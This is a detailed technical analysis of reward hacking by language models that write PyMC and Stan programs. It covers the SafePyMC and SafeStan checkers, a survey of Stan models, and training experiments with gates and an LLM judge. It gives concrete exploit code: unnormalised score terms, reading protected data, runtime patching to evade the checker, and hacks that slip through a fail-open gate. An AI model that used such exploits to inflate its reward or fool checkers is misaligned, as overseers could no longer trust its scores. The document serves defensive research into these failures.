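Most probabilistic languages have a documented way to add an arbitrary term to the log-likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues list these examples:

| Language | Construct | How it changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| PyMC | `pm.Potential`, custom `logp` | free score or custom density |
| Stan | `target +=` | free score |
| Pyro, NumPyro | `pyro.factor`, `numpyro.factor` | free score |
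| WebPPL | `factor(score)` | free score |
| Turing.jl | `@addlogprob!` | free score |
| Gen.jl | custom distribution with its own `logpdf` | custom density |
| BUGS, JAGS | "zeros" and "ones" tricks | observation of an invented value |

A custom density is as dangerous as a free score, because the program supplies the formula and nothing ensures that it integrates to 1.

The zeros trick adds a score s without any special construct. The program observes an invented 0 under a Poisson distribution with mean C − s, where the constant C is large enough to keep the mean positive. A Poisson distribution with mean m gives 0 a probability of e^(−m), so the observation multiplies the likelihood by e^(s − C). This factor never exceeds 1, but observing an invented value under a narrow Gaussian can raise the likelihood. A search for forbidden names would miss both tricks, so a checker also has to verify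 which values a program observes.

### SafePyMC

Running a PyMC program builds a model object, which records the program's random variables, observations and `Potential` terms. SafePyMC inspects this object before the evaluator estimates the likelihood. It rejects a program that

- contains any `Potential` term,
- uses an unrestricted custom density, through `DensityDist` or `CustomDist`, or
- fails to bind its observations to the data that the evaluator supplied.

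Inspecting the object is more reliable than searching the program's text for `Potential`. A text search misses a program that assembles the name from fragments, even though the term still appears in the object, and it flags a comment that mentions the name but adds no term.

These rules are looser than the core language's because none of them stops a program from reading the data before observing them. One exploit from the coin experiment computed the probability of heads from the recorded flips. It satisfies all three rules because it has no free score or custom density and it observes the supplied data. Inspecting the object more closely would not always reveal such a program. If the program averages the flips in ordinary Python, the object receives only a number such as 0.67, which could also have been a constant written in the program.

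SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest model. But Karwowski and colleagues chose the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, which relied on `Potential`, so the first rule was enough to catch them.

Python lets programs alter objects at run time, which opens another gap. A program could build an honest model and then swap the function that computes log-likelihoods for one that adds 10 to every result. The model object would contain no `Potential` term. SafePyMC could add a test for this swap, but the program could instead alter the simulation method, the numerical library or, if it runs in the same process, SafePyMC itself. No list of tests would therefore be complete.

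### Priors in Stan

Stan's compiler reads a program without running it, so the program can't alter the checker. But Stan is difficult to restrict because its programs work by adding to the score. A Stan program defines a log probability function (Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, 2017). The line `y ~ normal(0, 1)`, called a sampling statement, adds the log density of y to a total named `target`. The line `target += 10` adds 10 to the same total.

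Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2021), who built a compiler from Stan to Pyro, describe Stan as different in nature from generative languages such as Pyro. The core language is also generative, because its programs draw unknown values with `sample`. A Stan program declares its parameters without drawing them, and the inference software considers all their possible values. The line `beta ~ normal(0, 1)` gives `beta` a prior by adding a normal log density to the program's total log density.

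Ordinary Stan does not require that line. Omitting it replaces the prior density, which never exceeds 0.40, with the constant 1. The likelihood of every dataset then rises by a factor of at least 2.5, and the total mass becomes infinite. SafeStan therefore needs rules for parameters as well as for data.

### SafeStan's rules

SafeStan is a modified version of Stan's compiler. Whoever runs it lists the protected data, meaning the values that the model has to predict. The documentation, jkarwowski's *SafeStan (SStan) for stanc3*, sets out these rules:

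1. Each protected variable appears exactly once on the left of `~`, as a bare name. The program cannot use it before that, even in the blocks that prepare data and derived quantities, but can use it freely afterwards.
2. Each parameter has exactly one sampling statement, which comes before any other use of the parameter.
3. The program cannot use `target +=`, read the total with `target()`, or define or call functions whose names end in `_lp`, which can change the total from inside.
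4. The distribution in a sampling statement is one of Stan's own. User-defined densities are not allowed.
5. Sampling statements for protected data and parameters cannot appear inside loops.
6. They can appear in an `if` statement only when both branches have identical sampling effects.

A loop that ran twice would count the data twice, so if loops were allowed, the checker would have to work out how often each one runs. Stan users often write `y[n] ~ normal(beta * x[n], 1)` inside a loop over n. SafeStan bans loops and requires `y ~ normal(beta * x, 1)` instead, which covers the whole list at once.

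Karwowski and colleagues gave a longer version of the rules to a language model that translated programs into SafeStan. This version also bans `reject()` and `jacobian +=`, which is another way to change the total. A program could use `reject()` to discard parameter values after seeing the data, and the discarded mass would be missing from the total. The longer version also bars unprotected data, such as the predictors in a regression, from the left of `~`, but a program can use such data anywhere else. The list of protected variables is part of the trusted base, because if it omitted y, a program could read y freely and would never have to predict it.

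### One program through the check

This regression follows the rules when y is protected:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  vector[N] x;  // predictor, free to use
  vector[N] y;  // protected, must be predicted
}
parameters {
  real beta;
}
model {
  beta ~ normal(0, 1);
  y ~ normal(beta * x, 1);
}
```

The command `stanc --sstanc --sstan-protect=y model.stan` runs the ordinary type checker and then the SafeStan check. The first line of the model block gives beta its prior before beta is used anywhere else. In the next line, beta is therefore available, x is an unprotected predictor, `normal` is a built-in distribution, and y appears for the first time, as a bare name. At the end, beta and y each have exactly one sampling statement, so the compiler accepts the program.

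Swapping the two lines of the model block would not change the total, because the order of addition does not matter. SafeStan's simple rule would still reject the harmless program because it uses beta before its prior, but the author can easily restore the order.

In a later experiment, a language model trained to write Stan regressions produced this model block instead:

```stan
model {
  vector[N] residual;
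  residual = y - beta * x;
  target += sum(residual.^2);
}
```

This program earns a higher score the worse its predictions are. It also breaks SafeStan's rules in four ways: it reads y too early, never observes y, gives beta no prior and changes `target` directly. The compiler reports such faults as errors and gives their location in the program. Stan already had a static check, pedantic mode, but it only issues warnings. In an example from *'Pedantic Mode' is ready for your testing and feedback*, it warns that a parameter "was declared but does not participate in the model". Such warnings help a person who wants a correct model, but during training the faulty program has to be rejected.

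### What the core proof does not cover in Stan

Karwowski and colleagues designed SafeStan so that every program passing its full check is normalised, but they proved this only for the core language, which lacks some Stan features, such as bounds on parameters. If a Stan program declares a positive parameter with `real<lower=0> sigma` and then contains `sigma ~ normal(0, 1)`, Stan uses the positive half of the Gaussian without doubling it, so the total mass is one half.

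That mistake lowers the score, but other declarations can raise it. The declaration `simplex[2] p` creates two non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The first number determines the second, but `p ~ normal(0.5, 0.001)` scores both, so it counts the same density twice. As with a measurement observed twice, the mass is 1/(2σ√π), which is about 282 for σ = 0.001 and grows without limit as σ shrinks.

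Neither version of SafeStan's rules mentions declared constraints. Unless the compiler checks them separately, it would accept both programs, and the rules would be unsound for Stan as a whole. A designer can avoid this problem by fixing the parameter block in advance, as in the regression experiment, which allowed only a single unconstrained beta.

The evaluator also has to score programs with the same likelihood that the rules apply to. By default, Stan drops constant terms from sampling statements because they do not affect the posterior. In the regression above, this multiplies the likelihood by √(2π), or about 2.5, for each data point, which comes to about 1,560 for eight data points. A program could also choose a very large standard deviation without the usual penalty, which is one of the dropped constants. Karwowski and colleagues turned this default off in their regression experiment.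 SafeStan reserves a variable name for a trusted log-likelihood, but as jkarwowski notes, the compiler does not yet produce that value.

### Checking while the model writes

Constrained generation blocks forbidden text as the language model writes a program, whereas a compiler checks the program only once it is finished. The simplest version enforces a grammar, so the model can only write text that could still become a syntactically valid program. Type-constrained generation also checks how the program uses its variables and functions.

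Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, apply this idea to PyMC. After each statement, their system checks that

- the statement follows the grammar,
- its distributions exist in the library,
- their parameter names are correct,
- its variables already have definitions,
- the parameter values are in the permitted range, and
- they have the right types.

If a check fails, RefineStat discards the faulty fragment and the model tries again. In a worked example in *LLM-based Efficient Exploration for Probabilistic Program Synthesis with RefineStat* (Kanda, 2026), it rejects an invented distribution, `ExtNormal`, then a real distribution with the outdated parameter name `sd`, and accepts the version with `sigma`. At the highest temperature tested, which gives the most varied output, 11% of unconstrained programs ran successfully, compared with 21% under a grammar and 50% under RefineStat.

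None of the six checks concerns normalisation. The following line satisfies all of them:

`pm.Normal("y_obs", mu=y, sigma=0.001, observed=y)`

RefineStat next runs the program, applies seven diagnostics and requires the program to pass at least five. If it passes too few, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior. Among the programs that qualify, RefineStat picks the one with the best estimated score for predicting each data point from the others. On a benchmark with eight data points, the programs it found scored about −31. The line above would score about +48, because it uses each point as its own predicted mean. The diagnostics mostly check whether the simulation worked, so they may not catch this. RefineStat applies little optimisation pressure, since it does not train the language model and stops after collecting four qualifying programs, so training on the same score would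 be riskier.

SafeStan's rules could also be enforced during generation. The generator could block a second observation or an early use of y as soon as it appeared. A missing observation can be detected only at the end of the program, so the generator would have to keep the program from ending until it included an observation of y.

### What each kind of check does to training

How a rule affects learning depends on what happens to the forbidden programs. In the earlier group, seven honest programs score −2 and one hack scores +6. The table shows the advantages under the GRPO variant that subtracts the group's average.

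| Treatment of the hack | Its advantage | Advantage of each honest program |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +7 | −1 |
| Compiler rejects it and the trainer leaves it out | 0 | 0 |
| Trainer sets its reward to −100 | −85.75 | +12.25 |
| Generator blocks it and the model writes an eighth honest program | 0 | 0 |

Leaving rejected programs out of training removes the incentive to hack, but gives the model no direct reason to stop writing them. A model that often writes rejected programs learns from fewer examples per group. Karwowski and colleagues left out PyMC code that failed to run.

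A penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever the checker flags. It also raises the advantage of every honest program in its group by the same large amount, so differences in quality between those programs matter comparatively little. Smaller penalties later in training let these differences matter more. In the Stan regression experiment, the penalty for programs that did not compile shrank from −500 at the start of training to −30 at the end, and the penalty for ignoring the required interface shrank from −100 to −20.

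With constrained generation, every program in the group can contribute to learning. But blocking some text changes the probabilities of the rest, and the training algorithm has to use the changed probabilities because those produced the programs. Training also never penalizes the model for forbidden text, so the model may write some if a developer later removes the constraint.

### Failing open and failing closed

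A check that cannot process a program fails open if it lets the program through and fails closed if it rejects the program.

Karwowski and colleagues tried using SafeStan's rules to filter programs in a training run where the language model wrote PyMC. Their software translated each program into Stan, searched its source for suspicious signs and applied a lightweight version of the checker. The full check, cmdsafestan, also uses the modified compiler and its runtime, but it was switched off. SafeStan's design goal that every accepted program is normalised therefore does not cover the programs accepted in this run. The filter also relied on the translator being correct. The reward came from the original PyMC program, so if the translator had left out code that inflated the score, the checker would have approved a different program from the one that earned the reward.

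Programs that the software could not translate into Stan kept their reward, so the gate failed open. This made no difference in the 12-step run, because every program that ran in PyMC also had a translation. Over a longer run, training could favour hacks that use PyMC features with no Stan equivalent, because they would keep their full reward while similar hacks in translatable code were penalised.

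Failing closed removes that advantage, but it also rejects legitimate programs that use the same PyMC features. The trainer could reduce this problem by leaving untranslatable programs out of the update instead of penalising them. In the regression experiment, the model wrote Stan directly, so no translation was needed.

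## Which models can no longer be written

SafeStan's rules, which jkarwowski describes as intentionally conservative, also reject programs that have nothing wrong with them. How much this limits users depends on the kind of expressiveness lost. Some probability distributions may no longer have any program that describes them. Others may require a longer or differently organised program. In other cases, the rules may ban the usual way of writing a model but allow another that is just as short.

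### Distributions, structure and habits

The core language cannot express some simple distributions. Its only built-in distribution for real numbers is the Gaussian, whose density is above zero everywhere, and the density stays above zero after mixing Gaussians or averaging over random parameters. So no program can give a measurement a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A designer could fix this by adding the uniform distribution to the language.

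The core language can describe every distribution over coin flips. A program observes the first flip under some probability, then looks up the probability of each later flip in a table indexed by the flips it has already observed. For three flips the tables hold 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers, but for a hundred flips they hold about 10³⁰, too many for anyone to write such a program.

General-purpose languages raise the same problem, because nearly all of them can compute the same functions. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, compares them instead by how much of a program has to change when the language loses a construct. If a language with `while` loses `repeat s until e`, a programmer can replace each use with `s; while not e do s` and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Felleisen calls a construct macro-expressible if a fixed template like this can replace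 it.

Assignment, which changes a stored value, has no such template. With assignment, a procedure can count its own calls. Without it, the program must pass the current count into every call and get the new count back, so the code must change everywhere the program calls the procedure.

Felleisen proves that no template can replace a construct that makes previously interchangeable pieces of code behave differently. Assignment is such a construct. Calling `f(0)` twice and ignoring the first result is the same as calling it once, unless the language has assignment, in which case the first call may change what the second returns. Free scores break a similar law. As in the language of Dash and colleagues, deleting an unused random draw is harmless only if the draw cannot contain a score. Banning free scores therefore removes real expressive power but makes programs easier to reason about.

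Some models that the ban rejects can be rewritten in a permitted form. Suppose a modeller gives a slope β the prior `normal(0, 1)` and adds the free score −(β − 2)²/2 because an expert thinks the slope is near 2. The prior times the exponential of the score is a Gaussian density with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, multiplied by a constant of 0.26. The line `beta ~ normal(1, 0.71)` gives the same posterior and removes the constant, which was the original's only fault.

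### A survey of published Stan models

To estimate how many real models the rules exclude, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,193 Stan models, or 1,163 without duplicates. A language model tried to translate each one into SafeStan and labelled it compatible as written, compatible after minor changes, or incompatible because it needed major changes. Minor changes include reordering statements, replacing a loop with one statement for a whole list, and adding a uniform prior to a parameter that already has an upper and a lower bound.

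| Source | Models | Unchanged | Minor changes | Major changes | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Betancourt's case studies | 302 | 183 | 82 | 37 | 88% |
| Demos for the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 79% |
| ForestDB, a collection of generative models | 101 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 56% |
| Stan's own example models | 538 | 82 | 202 | 254 | 53% |
| Talks at StanCon, the Stan conference | 61 | 7 | 25 | 29 | 52% |
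| posteriordb, a set of test models | 147 | 14 | 58 | 75 | 49% |
| Total | 1,163 | 315 | 406 | 442 | 62% |

The total depends heavily on one author's models. Betancourt's case studies make up about a quarter of the sample but 58% of the models that pass unchanged. Without them, 53% of the remaining models are compatible and only 15% pass unchanged. Most of the sample comes from teaching material, talks and test collections, though Karwowski and colleagues treat it as representing "models used in practice".

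Karwowski and colleagues also report that 8 of 10 randomly chosen models found online were compatible. This sample is much smaller, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (44% to 97%) and the result is consistent with the figure of 62%.

### Checking the labels

Karwowski and colleagues compared the results of running the original models in ordinary Stan and the accepted translations in SafeStan. This would catch many translations that changed the model, although some runs may have used small synthetic datasets. They did no comparable check on the 442 rejections. If the language model overlooked a short rewrite, the survey counts a compatible model as lost, and the 62% estimate of compatible models is too low.

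Another feature of the survey could make the figure too high. The instructions allowed a translation to add a copy of the protected data to the input file. In one of their worked examples, a program computes the average of the outcomes y before observing them, which SafeStan forbids. The translation adds a variable called `y_safestan_copy`, leaves it unprotected and computes the average from that. The example is harmless because the program never uses the average. But with continuous data, a program that had such a copy could also contain this line:

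`y ~ normal(y_safestan_copy, 0.001)`

A program that reads a copy of a protected variable would predict every value almost perfectly and still satisfy the rules, because the copy is not on the protected list. Comparing results does not reveal the problem, since the copy holds the same numbers as the original. The designer controls the input file in training, so a program that needed a copy would fail. Karwowski and colleagues do not report how many of the 406 minor changes relied on a copy.

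### Models that never had a marginal likelihood

The language model also gave reasons for its rejections:

| Obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or improper priors | 164 |
| Likelihoods that would need their own built-in distribution | 109 |
| Changes to how the program receives protected data | 50 |
| Custom priors | 43 |
| Mixtures | 40 |
| Outside these categories | 36 |

Karwowski and colleagues argue that the improper priors and mixtures are easy to fix. Modelers can replace an improper prior with a proper one, and SafeStan could include a built-in mixture. These changes would make 204 more models compatible, for a total of 925 of 1,163 (79.5%), but only if those models have no other obstacle. The mixture example in the survey's instructions has two obstacles, because it also lacks priors for its two means.

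An improper prior spreads a constant density c over an infinite range, so its total is infinite. Suppose a measurement y has an unknown mean μ with such a prior, and a standard deviation of 1. Then

Z(y) = ∫ N(y; μ, 1) c dμ = c.

This model gives every measurement the same likelihood, c. Because c is a constant factor, it doesn't change the posterior, but raising it from 1 to 1,000 adds 6.9 nats to the score. Excluding the model doesn't harm a search for high marginal likelihood, because the model's marginal likelihood is meaningless.

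Replacing the flat prior with a wide Gaussian makes the model normalised, but the width then affects the score. At y = 0, a prior with standard deviation 10 scores 4.6 nats higher than one with standard deviation 1,000, although both give almost the same posterior for μ. An automatic translation that set the width would therefore also determine much of the score.

Improper priors can be legitimate when the reward scores the prediction of a new point given the training data. The Stan regression experiment used such a reward, computed as the log-likelihood of the training data together with a new point, minus that of the training data alone. After one training measurement y₁, for example, the flat prior predicts that the next measurement follows a Gaussian with mean y₁ and standard deviation √2. This prediction is normalised because c cancels. Under this reward, the ban excludes models that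 could compete fairly, but the loss is small because a very wide proper prior makes almost the same predictions.

### Hidden states and censored data

The 109 models that would need their own built-in distributions are a more serious loss. They include hidden Markov models, survival models with censored data, and capture-recapture models of animal populations. A correctly written model of any of these types is normalised if its priors are proper. SafeStan rejects these models because they compute the likelihood by hand and add it with `target +=`.

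A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on a changing, unseen state. For example, a machine may be working or faulty in any given hour, and its sensor readings have a different mean in each state. The likelihood of 100 hourly readings is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories. Stan has no discrete parameters, so it cannot represent the states directly, and the author has to write code for the sum. The usual method, the forward algorithm, keeps one number per state, the joint likelihood of the readings so far and the current state. Each hour it updates the number for state j:

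aₜ(j) = N(yₜ; mⱼ, 1) × Σᵢ aₜ₋₁(i) P(i → j)

Here mⱼ is the mean reading in state j and P(i → j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The likelihood is the sum of the two numbers after the last hour.

The total mass is 1 if the starting probabilities add up to 1 and the transition probabilities out of each state do too. If the transition probabilities out of each state added up to 1.1, the mass after 100 hours would be 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500. A checker would have to analyze what the author's algorithm computes to accept the correct version and reject this one. Programs in the core language avoid this problem because they can sample the state each hour and then observe the reading. The loss comes from Stan's lack of discrete parameters, not from the three typing rules.

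Censoring means that some data points are known only to lie beyond a limit. In a twelve-month medical study, the record for each patient is either a time of death or a note that the patient was still alive at the end. If deaths occur at a constant monthly rate λ, a death at time t has density λe^(−λt), and survival to the end has probability e^(−12λ). Death within twelve months has probability 1 − e^(−12λ), so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. The core language can represent such a record as either a number or a marker, but it has no built-in distribution over values of that type, so it cannot express this model for such records without a new operation.

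In a capture-recapture study, biologists mark animals and record which ones they see again. Suppose an animal survives the year with probability 0.8, and the biologists see half of the survivors. A marked animal then goes unseen with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, since it may have died or survived unnoticed, and is seen with probability 0.4. Over several years, the likelihood again becomes a sum over hidden states.

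### Restoring a mixture

Mixtures show how a language can recover a lost model. Suppose 30% of measurements come from a group with mean a and the rest from a group with mean b. A Stan author would usually write this:

```stan
for (n in 1:N)
  target += log_mix(0.3, normal_lpdf(y[n] | a, 1),
                         normal_lpdf(y[n] | b, 1));
```

SafeStan bans `target +=`, but its written rules appear to allow a less direct version. It gives each measurement an extra parameter u between 0 and 1, which decides the measurement's group:

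```stan
u ~ uniform(0, 1);
for (n in 1:N)
  m[n] = u[n] < 0.3 ? a : b;
y ~ normal(m, 1);
```

The loop only computes means, so it does not break the rule against observing data inside loops. Averaging over u gives exactly the original mixture. However, a hundred measurements add a hundred parameters to average over, and the density jumps wherever some u crosses 0.3, which is awkward for Stan's standard sampler because it follows gradients. The same trick works for a hidden Markov model. SafeStan can still describe both distributions, but only through programs that are much harder to evaluate.

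A trusted primitive is a built-in operation that the language's developers write and check, and that programs can use without seeing or changing its internals. With a mixture primitive, the model takes one line, such as `y ~ normal_mix(0.3, a, b, 1)`. The program chooses the weight and the means, and the primitive combines the two densities with weights that add to 1, as the core language's mixture operation does.

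The soundness proof assumes that every added operation preserves normalisation, so the guarantee now depends on the primitive's code. Suppose the mixture primitive accepted two separate weights and did not check their sum. A program could set both to 1 and double its likelihood on every measurement, gaining 69 nats on a hundred measurements. The ban on adding distributions would then be pointless, because programs could add them through the primitive.

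Less obvious mistakes can inflate a program's score just as well. For example, a censoring primitive might take a death rate and a cutoff, and compute the probability of surviving to the cutoff correctly but still allow deaths after it. A program could then set the cutoff to 0 months. Each survivor would have a probability of 1, since everyone is alive at the start, and each recorded death would keep its usual density, so the total probability mass would be 2 instead of 1. At a death rate of 0.1 per month, the program would gain 1.2 nats for every survivor. A correct primitive would give the recorded deaths a density of zero, so setting the cutoff to 0 would ruin the program's score.

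If primitives restored all 109 models, projected compatibility would rise from 79.5% to 89%. But these models use more than a dozen likelihood families, including those for topic models, unreliable raters and reaction times. Each primitive would need its own formula, numerical code and proof.

Many of these likelihoods are sums over hidden discrete states, so a single general operation might replace several primitives. Programs would sample the states, as in the core language, and the compiler would compute the sum. Developers would have to trust one complicated piece of code instead of many simpler ones. They could test either design by integrating the likelihood over all possible data at chosen parameter values, but this can miss errors that appear only at other values.

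### Costs that nobody has measured

Karwowski and colleagues say they have not formally investigated how much expressive power the safe fragment loses. Their survey counts existing models, so it does not show how the restriction affects a language model that has to write new ones.

Language models may write SafeStan less well than ordinary Stan, because the public code they learn from follows the habits of ordinary Stan. Only 27% of the surveyed Stan models passed unchanged, so a language model that imitated them would have many of its early programs rejected. Training could correct this, although small changes were enough for only 406 of the 848 Stan models that did not pass unchanged. The survey does not show how well language models write SafeStan from scratch, because its language model translated finished programs and had a long list of rules to consult. Felleisen conjectures that programs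 in less expressive languages contain more repeated patterns, which make them harder to understand. If so, language models might also make more mistakes in SafeStan. A direct test would give the same language model the same tasks in both languages and compare the honest programs it produces.

The survey also gives every model equal weight, but the result of a search for the best model depends mostly on the few that fit well. Suppose half of the measurements cluster around −3 and half around 3, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The correct mixture scores about −2.11 nats per measurement on average, and the best single Gaussian about −2.57. Across 100 measurements, a search that could not find the mixture would score about 46 nats lower, however many other models the language still allowed.

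Only 49% of the models in posteriordb are compatible with the restriction. This does not establish that the restriction falls hardest on sophisticated models, because the curators chose models to test inference algorithms rather than to fit data best. To measure the loss, one could take a varied set of real datasets, find the best normalised model for each in ordinary Stan and in SafeStan, and compare their scores on held-out data.

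## Does the restriction hold up during training?

A restriction is worth the models it rules out only if it stops a language model from inflating its score during training. The soundness theorem guarantees this for the core language. The checkers for PyMC and Stan cover far more constructs and may contain bugs, so a language model might still learn to write a program that a checker accepts even though its total mass is wrong. Karwowski and colleagues ran several training experiments that bear on this.

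### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of a gate needs four things:

1. **Matched runs.** The runs with and without the gate use the same model, prompts, data, batch size and number of steps, so that only the gate can explain a difference.
2. **Frequent hacking without the gate.** Otherwise a clean gated run may only mean that there was nothing to stop.
3. **An independent audit.** A gate cannot reveal the bad programs that it accepts by mistake.
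4. **Enough programs and enough runs.** With too few of either, a clean result could easily be luck.

The audit should also report the share of bad programs among everything the model writes, to show whether training with the gate reduced hacking. It should separately report the share among programs the gate accepts, to show whether the gate's guarantee holds.

*Steering RL Training* compares ways of preventing reward hacking and also includes runs without the loophole. An intervention succeeds if the model cheats no more than in those runs and performs at least as well. Such a run would be easy to set up for three coin flips. The evaluator would add up the likelihoods of all eight possible datasets to get M, then subtract log M from the reward, so the model would gain no reward by making M differ from 1.

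### Replaying old exploits

The simplest test is to run a checker on programs from finished training runs. SafePyMC caught all 20 collected exploits in such a test, but a search for the word `Potential` would have caught them too. The test included only one honest program, so it provides very little evidence about how often the checker rejects honest programs.

In a larger replay of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC processed every program without an error and rejected all 116 that had earned a positive reward. It must also have rejected many programs with ordinary scores, because the two main coin runs produced 1,410 valid programs with a `Potential` term and only 106 with a positive reward.

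In a replay, the model that wrote the programs had no reason to avoid the checker. Once a checker affects the reward during training, the exploits it catches stop working, and the model has more reason to use the ones it misses. For example, SafePyMC's rules allow the coin program that computed the probability of heads from the recorded flips. That program's reward of 0 beats the best honest average of −1.94, so training with SafePyMC as the gate would probably favour it. Karwowski and colleagues used SafePyMC only on finished runs, so they did not test this.

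### Two gates in the training loop

Karwowski and colleagues did use two other gates during training. One translated PyMC programs into Stan and applied SafeStan's rules to them, with the full compiler check switched off. The run produced 4,800 programs over 12 steps, half as many per step as the main runs. A search for suspicious patterns flagged seven programs, and the checker caught one more, which branched on the data. Five of these eight were flagged only for certain words in a comment, so the gate penalised at most three programs for what their code did.

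The other gate was a language model, GPT-5.2, which read each program and judged whether it was honest. In a 12-step run of 9,600 programs, it gave five of them a penalty of −100. One of the five contained this term:

`pm.Potential('data_structure', pm.math.log(1 + pm.math.exp(-d * n)))`

Here d is the number of flips. With d = 3 and n = 1, the term multiplies every likelihood by 1 + e⁻³, or 1.0498. The total-mass check ignores differences of up to 0.05, so this program passed, but the judge caught it by reading the code. This bonus adds 0.049 nats, about a third of the 0.14 nats that honest modelling could gain over the simplest program.

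The total-mass check also served as an independent audit of a sample of programs. It found 11 unnormalised programs among 961 from six ungated runs (1.1%) and none among 638 from three gated runs. The table shows what the ungated rate would imply for each gate.

| | SafeStan-based gate | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the 12-step run | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Programs penalised | 8 | 5 |
| Unnormalised programs expected at the ungated rate | 55 | 110 |
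| Programs audited | 218 | 420 |
| Unnormalised programs found by the audit | 0 | 0 |
| Unnormalised programs expected in the audit at the ungated rate | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The expected numbers for the full runs are slightly too high because some programs did not run. Even so, the SafeStan-based gate penalised only eight programs, far fewer than the 55 or so bad ones expected. Either the gate missed most of the bad programs or the model wrote far fewer than in the ungated runs. The clean audit supports the second explanation. But the gate can hardly have taught the model to stop hacking by penalising eight programs, five of them for their comments. More likely, this run would have had little hacking even without the gate, perhaps because it was short or differed from the ungated runs in some other way.

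Karwowski and colleagues came close to saying this themselves when they wrote that using the gates in a setting where likelihood hacking emerges "would likely suppress the discovered exploit families". They were predicting the result of an experiment they had not yet done. They also reported that the gates did not impair learning, which is unsurprising because the gates affected about one program in a thousand.

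### What zero failures in 218 programs can show

Suppose the SafeStan-based gate had no effect, and each program had the same 1.1% chance of being unnormalised as in the ungated runs. If the programs were independent, the chance of finding none in 218 would be

(1 − 11/961)²¹⁸ ≈ 0.08.

A gate that had no effect would still produce zero failures in 218 programs about 8% of the time. This calculation treats the ungated failure rate as exact, although it comes from only 11 failures. Fisher's exact test, which allows for that uncertainty, gives about 10%. At the 95% level, zero failures is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%, which is higher than the rate without a gate.

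The same test gives a more impressive figure, 0.4%, for the 638 programs from both gates combined. But about two thirds of those programs come from runs with the judge, which does not restrict the language, so they are not evidence for SafeStan.

The programs were not independent either. All the programs in a run come from one model as it changes, and many answer the same prompt. If the model writes a successful hack, training makes similar programs more likely, so failures tend to come in clusters. If they came in clusters of five, the 2.5 expected failures would amount to half a cluster, and a useless gate would produce a sample with no failures about 60% of the time.

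Runs also differ by chance. The 11 failures could all have come from one or two of the six ungated runs, in which case a single run would normally be clean with or without a gate. Even a few runs can be misleading. In the work on monitors, penalties that looked reliable in three runs mostly failed when Wong and colleagues used ten.

### A larger model that writes Stan

In the longest experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, to write Stan directly, which avoided translation. Training ran for 200 steps with 256 programs per step. The task was to predict y from x, using eight training points and eight test points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 2.3. SafeStan checked the programs, but those that broke its rules could still earn high rewards, so the experiment shows what happens without a gate.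 There was no matching run with one.

The reward was the average log density that a program gave to new points. A program that knew the true slope and noise level would average

−½ log(2πe × 2.3²) ≈ −2.25 nats.

The average reward was −2.86, so honest programs could still gain about 0.6 nats. The hacking program found at epoch 88 earned 1,841.57 by adding its squared prediction errors to its score. The evaluator averaged over a grid of slopes, with exponentially more weight on larger errors, so the worst slope dominated the average. The reward was therefore roughly that slope's mean squared error, so its predictions were typically off by about 43 units.

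The prompts gave the model some help with hacking. One of them described "unnormalized log density terms" as a way to get a high score, with an example that used `target +=` to score every data point twice. The example would not have raised the score, because its total mass for a new point is about 0.36, but it showed the model which construct to use. This is reasonable for an ungated comparison run, since the run is meant to produce hacking.

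Even with this help, hacking did not become dominant. Programs that added up squared errors also appeared in batches 10 and 28, and a program in batch 66 multiplied a genuine log density by a large negative number, so that bad predictions raised the score. The share of answer groups containing a hack seemed to rise during training, but the 95% confidence interval for the trend (−0.002 to 0.138) includes zero.

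Meanwhile, the programs became much less varied. By the end, only about 5% were distinct, roughly 13 of the 256 in each step. GRPO learns little from a group of near-identical programs, because their scores hardly differ from the group's average. The model settled on a small set of correct programs with ordinary scores, although hacks with far higher scores kept appearing. Karwowski and colleagues made about 15 full or partial runs and could not get the model to learn the hacks reliably. They did not have time to try the usual remedies, such as rewarding varied output or training repeatedly on stored high-scoring programs.

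This run ended with honest programs without a gate, and a gated version probably would have too, so the experiment cannot show that SafeStan would hold against a model that persistently pursued exploits. It does show that Stan allows exploits whose reward gains are thousands of times larger than any honest gain, and that a 7-billion-parameter model can write them.

### How the paper's claim changed

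Karwowski and colleagues have described these results in three ways in the paper's abstract. In the March 2026 version, they wrote that SafeStan "prevents" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the August version, which is in the conference proceedings, they changed "prevents" to "suppresses". In the latest version, they write that the checks rejected every exploit family discovered in the experiments.

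Each change weakened the claim. "Prevents" implies that no hacking program gets through, however hard a model is trained. "Suppresses" implies that the gate reduces hacking, and showing this would require matched runs in which hacking was common without the gate. The latest wording describes how the checkers classified a known collection of programs, which the replays support. It leaves open whether SafeStan alone would have caught every family during training, since according to the paper's discussion, "at least one gate" rejected each family.

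### An experiment that could settle it

No independent replication or stronger test appears to have been published by early December 2026. A better experiment would not need a large budget, since the final regression run took about six hours on one GPU.

The hardest part is getting the ungated model to hack often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difficulty with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily after fine-tuning. This may matter less for likelihood hacking, where the same exploit earns a free score on every problem. Still, the coin and regression experiments both used Qwen models, so it would be sensible to try another model family.

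Another option is to teach the model some exploits first. According to *Countdown-Code*, a model can learn to hack when only 1% of its fine-tuning examples contain hacks, and later reinforcement learning amplifies the hacking. The experimenters could fine-tune one model on a few likelihood hacks and use copies of it for both the gated and ungated runs. The examples should include hacks that don't use free scores, such as reading the data early. Otherwise the gate would only have to block free scores, which every checker already forbids.

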